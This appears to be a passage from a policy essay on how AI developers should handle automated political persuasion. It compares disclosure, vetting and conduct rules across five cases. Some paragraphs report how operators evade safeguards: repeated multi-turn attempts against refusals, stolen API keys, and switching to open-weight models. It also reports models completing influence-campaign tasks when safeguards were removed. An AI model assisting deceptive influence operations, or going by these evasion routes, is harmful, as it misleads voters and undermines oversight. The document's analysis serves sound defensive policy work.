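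The disclosure rule is hard for developers to enforce because they supply the text but usually don't publish it. A model can label every reply, but the operator can delete the label before posting. Disclosure also doesn't limit volume, so a thousand labelled bots could still bury the replies of two residents who had just voted.

**Developers could permit only vetted operators.** Vetting gives them information that a request leaves out. They can ask an organisation which accounts it will use, who pays for them and who will answer for mistakes before granting access, and withdraw access if it breaks its promises. OpenAI used to track all its customers more closely. According to the change log in its usage policies, it required developers to register their applications until November 2022, then relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

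Requiring approval would let a private company decide who can argue at scale. A national charity with lawyers could probably pass the review, but a neighbourhood group that noticed a rumour on Monday might still be waiting for an answer on election day. Approved access can also be stolen. In one group of cyberattacks that Anthropic investigated in 2026, criminals stole companies' API keys, which work like passwords for software that uses an AI service, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who stole an election office's key could use that office's permission to post.

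**A developer could judge the conduct and ignore the cause.** It would refuse to help with invented people, hidden coordination or fabricated evidence, even for an operator whose cause it supported. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations by conduct, as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they intend. Anthropic's current election rules also focus on deception. Under this approach, a developer would have refused to help either the French or the Russian accounts in the Central African Republic.

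This rule is the easiest to defend as politically neutral, and it makes good use of what developers can see. Its main weakness is that much of the deception happens where developers can't see it. A request for one ordinary comment about electricity prices contains no sign that the comment will appear under a stolen photograph and a false name. The rule also doesn't restrain an honest operator who posts too much.

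Combining the conduct rule with disclosure would fix some of these problems. A developer could require anyone who automates public posts to register the accounts they use, then check whether a sample of the posts still carry their labels. A citizen would have to register only one account. A dishonest operator could leave accounts off the list, but if an unregistered account published the model's replies, the developer would have good reason to investigate without having to judge the argument.

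Registration would be risky for people who need to stay anonymous. A dissident might trust a platform enough to post there under a pseudonym but not want an AI company to know who was behind it. The developer could reduce the risk by asking only for the account's name and keeping it separate from billing records. It could also exempt people who use a model to draft posts they publish themselves.

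### Five cases

The rules give different answers in five cases:

| Case | Refuse all automated persuasion | Permit with disclosure | Permit only vetted operators | Judge the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An election office's bot corrects polling hours | Refuse, unless plain facts are exempt | Permit with a label | Permit; the office is easy to verify | Permit |
| A party runs a hundred invented personas | Refuse | Refuse unless every account names the party | Depends on the terms, since the party is easy to verify | Refuse, even if every claim is true |
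| A foreign ministry answers claims about its country | Refuse | Permit under the ministry's name | The developer must choose which governments to trust | Permit under the ministry's name |
| A citizen's agent posts under the citizen's name | Refuse, but the citizen may post a draft | Permit if the posts identify the AI | Refuse in practice, since vetting millions of people is impractical | Permit if the citizen authorised it |
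| A platform's fact-checker answers users | Refuse if a verdict counts as persuasion | Permit with a label | Permit, though the platform may be vetting itself | Permit |

The election office has the strongest case for automation because it has the facts and a late answer can keep someone from voting. OpenAI's current policies seem to allow its bot, though they require human review of automated actions that materially affect people's rights. Telling voters when they can vote might count as such an action. The office could meet that requirement by having staff approve the bot's replies before polling day, as long as someone updated them if a polling station closed early.

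Vetting alone would not stop a political party from using its access to a model to invent a hundred voters, because a party has an office, a bank account and public leaders, and so could pass an identity check. Requiring each account to disclose that the party runs it would remove most of the reason to do this, since one account could make the same arguments as a hundred.

The foreign ministry is a harder case. A rule about conduct would let a ministry openly deny a report of an atrocity whether the report was true or false. Readers would know that a government was speaking in its own interest, but they could still believe it. A developer could refuse to help with denials it knew were false, but it would rarely know in the first hours after an attack.

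If the developer chose between ministries instead, it would have to judge governments. In its policy on exceptions, OpenAI supports national security uses that "strengthen democratic governance". This condition concerns the cause, so an elected government can meet it while behaving deceptively. The United States was a democracy when its military posed as Filipinos. A better condition would require any government's AI to post only under that government's name.

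A rule about conduct needs disclosure as well, as the case of the citizen's agent shows. An agent that posts under its owner's name is not impersonating anyone, and the owner may agree with everything it posts. But readers will assume that the owner wrote the posts and will read their replies, a mistake that a short label corrects.

OpenAI's campaigning ban applies to this citizen too. The rules would let them get help with a speech and give it at a town meeting, but not set an agent to defend a candidate in reply threads all day. Treating the two differently makes sense because a speaker has to stand up and take responsibility for each speech. Still, a limit on the number of posts would address the problem more directly than a ban.

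It is hard to ensure that the platform's fact-checker is independent. X runs both the platform and Grok, so if developers vetted operators, X would in effect be approving itself. None of the four rules stops a platform from checking its critics more often than its supporters. Community Notes raters offer some protection, but they don't review Grok's own replies.

### Does refusal disarm only the scrupulous?

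Opponents of strict rules argue that honest groups will accept a model's refusal, while influence operations will switch to a model that doesn't refuse. If they are right, refusing would leave only the dishonest side's bots in public discourse.

If the developers of closed models refuse these operations, the operators can switch to open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight and closed models using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He calculated that the best open-weight model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap may matter even less for persuasion, since extra computing power added little in the persuasion experiments and special training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

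Anthropic reports that all its 2026 cases of influence operations involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Losing access to the most advanced closed models would not have hindered these operators much.

One early case went much as the critics would predict. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a congressman running for president. According to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the political group behind the project reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

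A refusal in 2026 also seems to have had limited effect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Those operations had hundreds of staff and ran models on their own machines, so they did not depend on one company's chatbot.

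Refusals can also fail when someone keeps trying. In Anthropic's April tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 single requests about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. In longer simulated conversations using an influence operation's tactics, it did so 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 90%. An operator with an independent 6% chance of success in each conversation would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but an honest group would probably stop after the first refusal.

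The real chance should be lower, because Anthropic also monitors accounts and can ban someone who keeps making suspicious requests. Its safeguards were more effective against full automation. When it asked its newest models to plan and run entire influence campaigns without human help, they refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that the models would still need substantial human direction in practice.

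Models also differ in how well they follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average against OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may have improved. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories, while models from three other companies usually complied. An operator refused by one company's model could have taken the same request to another company's without running an open-weight model.

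Yet many influence operations use closed models. OpenAI found that two Chinese operations used American AI to write posts about American AI, but could not determine why. Convenience is a likely reason, since an operator who uses ChatGPT doesn't have to buy hardware or maintain a model. The operator also may not expect anyone to investigate.

Closed developers can read the prompts, link accounts to one another and warn platforms, an advantage that critics of refusal tend to overlook. Much of what researchers know about the operations of 2026 comes from such investigations. An operation that moves to running models on its own machines escapes this scrutiny, so driving every operator away would cut off this source of evidence. But a developer can't knowingly keep helping a deceptive campaign in order to watch it. The sensible course is to refuse the deceptive work, investigate the account and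 share the findings.

Honest groups can switch models too. OpenAI's campaigning ban applies only to its own services, so a civic group can honestly choose a different supplier. It could use Claude within Anthropic's rules or run an open-weight model, since tasks like explaining when a polling station closes don't require the most advanced model.

Many honest groups lack the staff to run an open-weight model safely. A large party can hire engineers to do it, but a county election office with three employees probably can't, and neither can a volunteer group that starts work the week before a vote. A blanket refusal by developers therefore favours well-funded organisations, scrupulous or not, over small ones. If developers refuse only deceptive conduct, the small office keeps access to a convenient tool, and an operation that wants fake voters has to go elsewhere.

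### Who decides which campaign gets an answer?

A developer can apply the same rule to every request and still influence politics through its choice of rule. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". By the same reasoning, a company that let bots rebut only the campaigns it considered harmful would be choosing a side in each dispute.

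The problem is worse when the model developer has a stake in the dispute. Imagine a town about to vote on whether to allow a new data centre. Foreign accounts posing as residents argue against it, and so do many real residents. OpenAI's campaigning ban would at least be even-handed, because it would stop both sides from automating their replies with its models. But if the company that wanted to build the data centre asked for an exception to answer the foreign accounts, OpenAI would be deciding who could argue about its own industry.

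OpenAI described the two Chinese campaigns as attacks on a foundation of American technological leadership. It may be right, and it disclosed that it was a target itself, but its judgement of which arguments about data centres deserved a reply would not be neutral. Its evidence that the accounts were fake is more useful to the public, because other investigators can check it and it leaves real residents free to disagree.

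Fair treatment within a conversation is easier to test. Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, drawing on Claude's constitution, its public statement of the values it wants the model to have. It tests for this equal treatment before each launch. A model would score poorly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for its opposite. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

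Such tests matter for counter-messaging because a model that wrote better rebuttals for one party would give that party an advantage even if both had access to it. But the tests can't show whether the model's users answer both parties' falsehoods. A civic group could get equally good rebuttals for every request but only ask for help against one party.

Equal numbers of replies would not be fair either. Suppose a group finds 100 false claims about an election, 80 that help one party and 20 that help the other. If it applies the same standard to all of them, it will correct claims that help the first party four times as often. To even out the totals, it would have to leave 60 false claims unanswered. The first party will complain of bias if the group corrects every claim, but the other party would have a better reason to complain if the group left those 60 unanswered.

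The operator should decide which claims its agents answer. The developer is poorly placed to do so because it sees only the requests that reach its model, not the claims the operator ignored. The operator can publish its criteria and a list of every claim it considered, and the developer can require this of large automated services without approving individual replies. A public list would be excessive for a citizen with one agent.

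Developers should be most open about exceptions, because granting one means choosing between speakers. If OpenAI or another company gave a government or political party permission that others lacked, the company should publish the organisation's name, the purpose and the accounts involved. A campaign of public replies under a government's own name does not need to be secret, although some national security work does.
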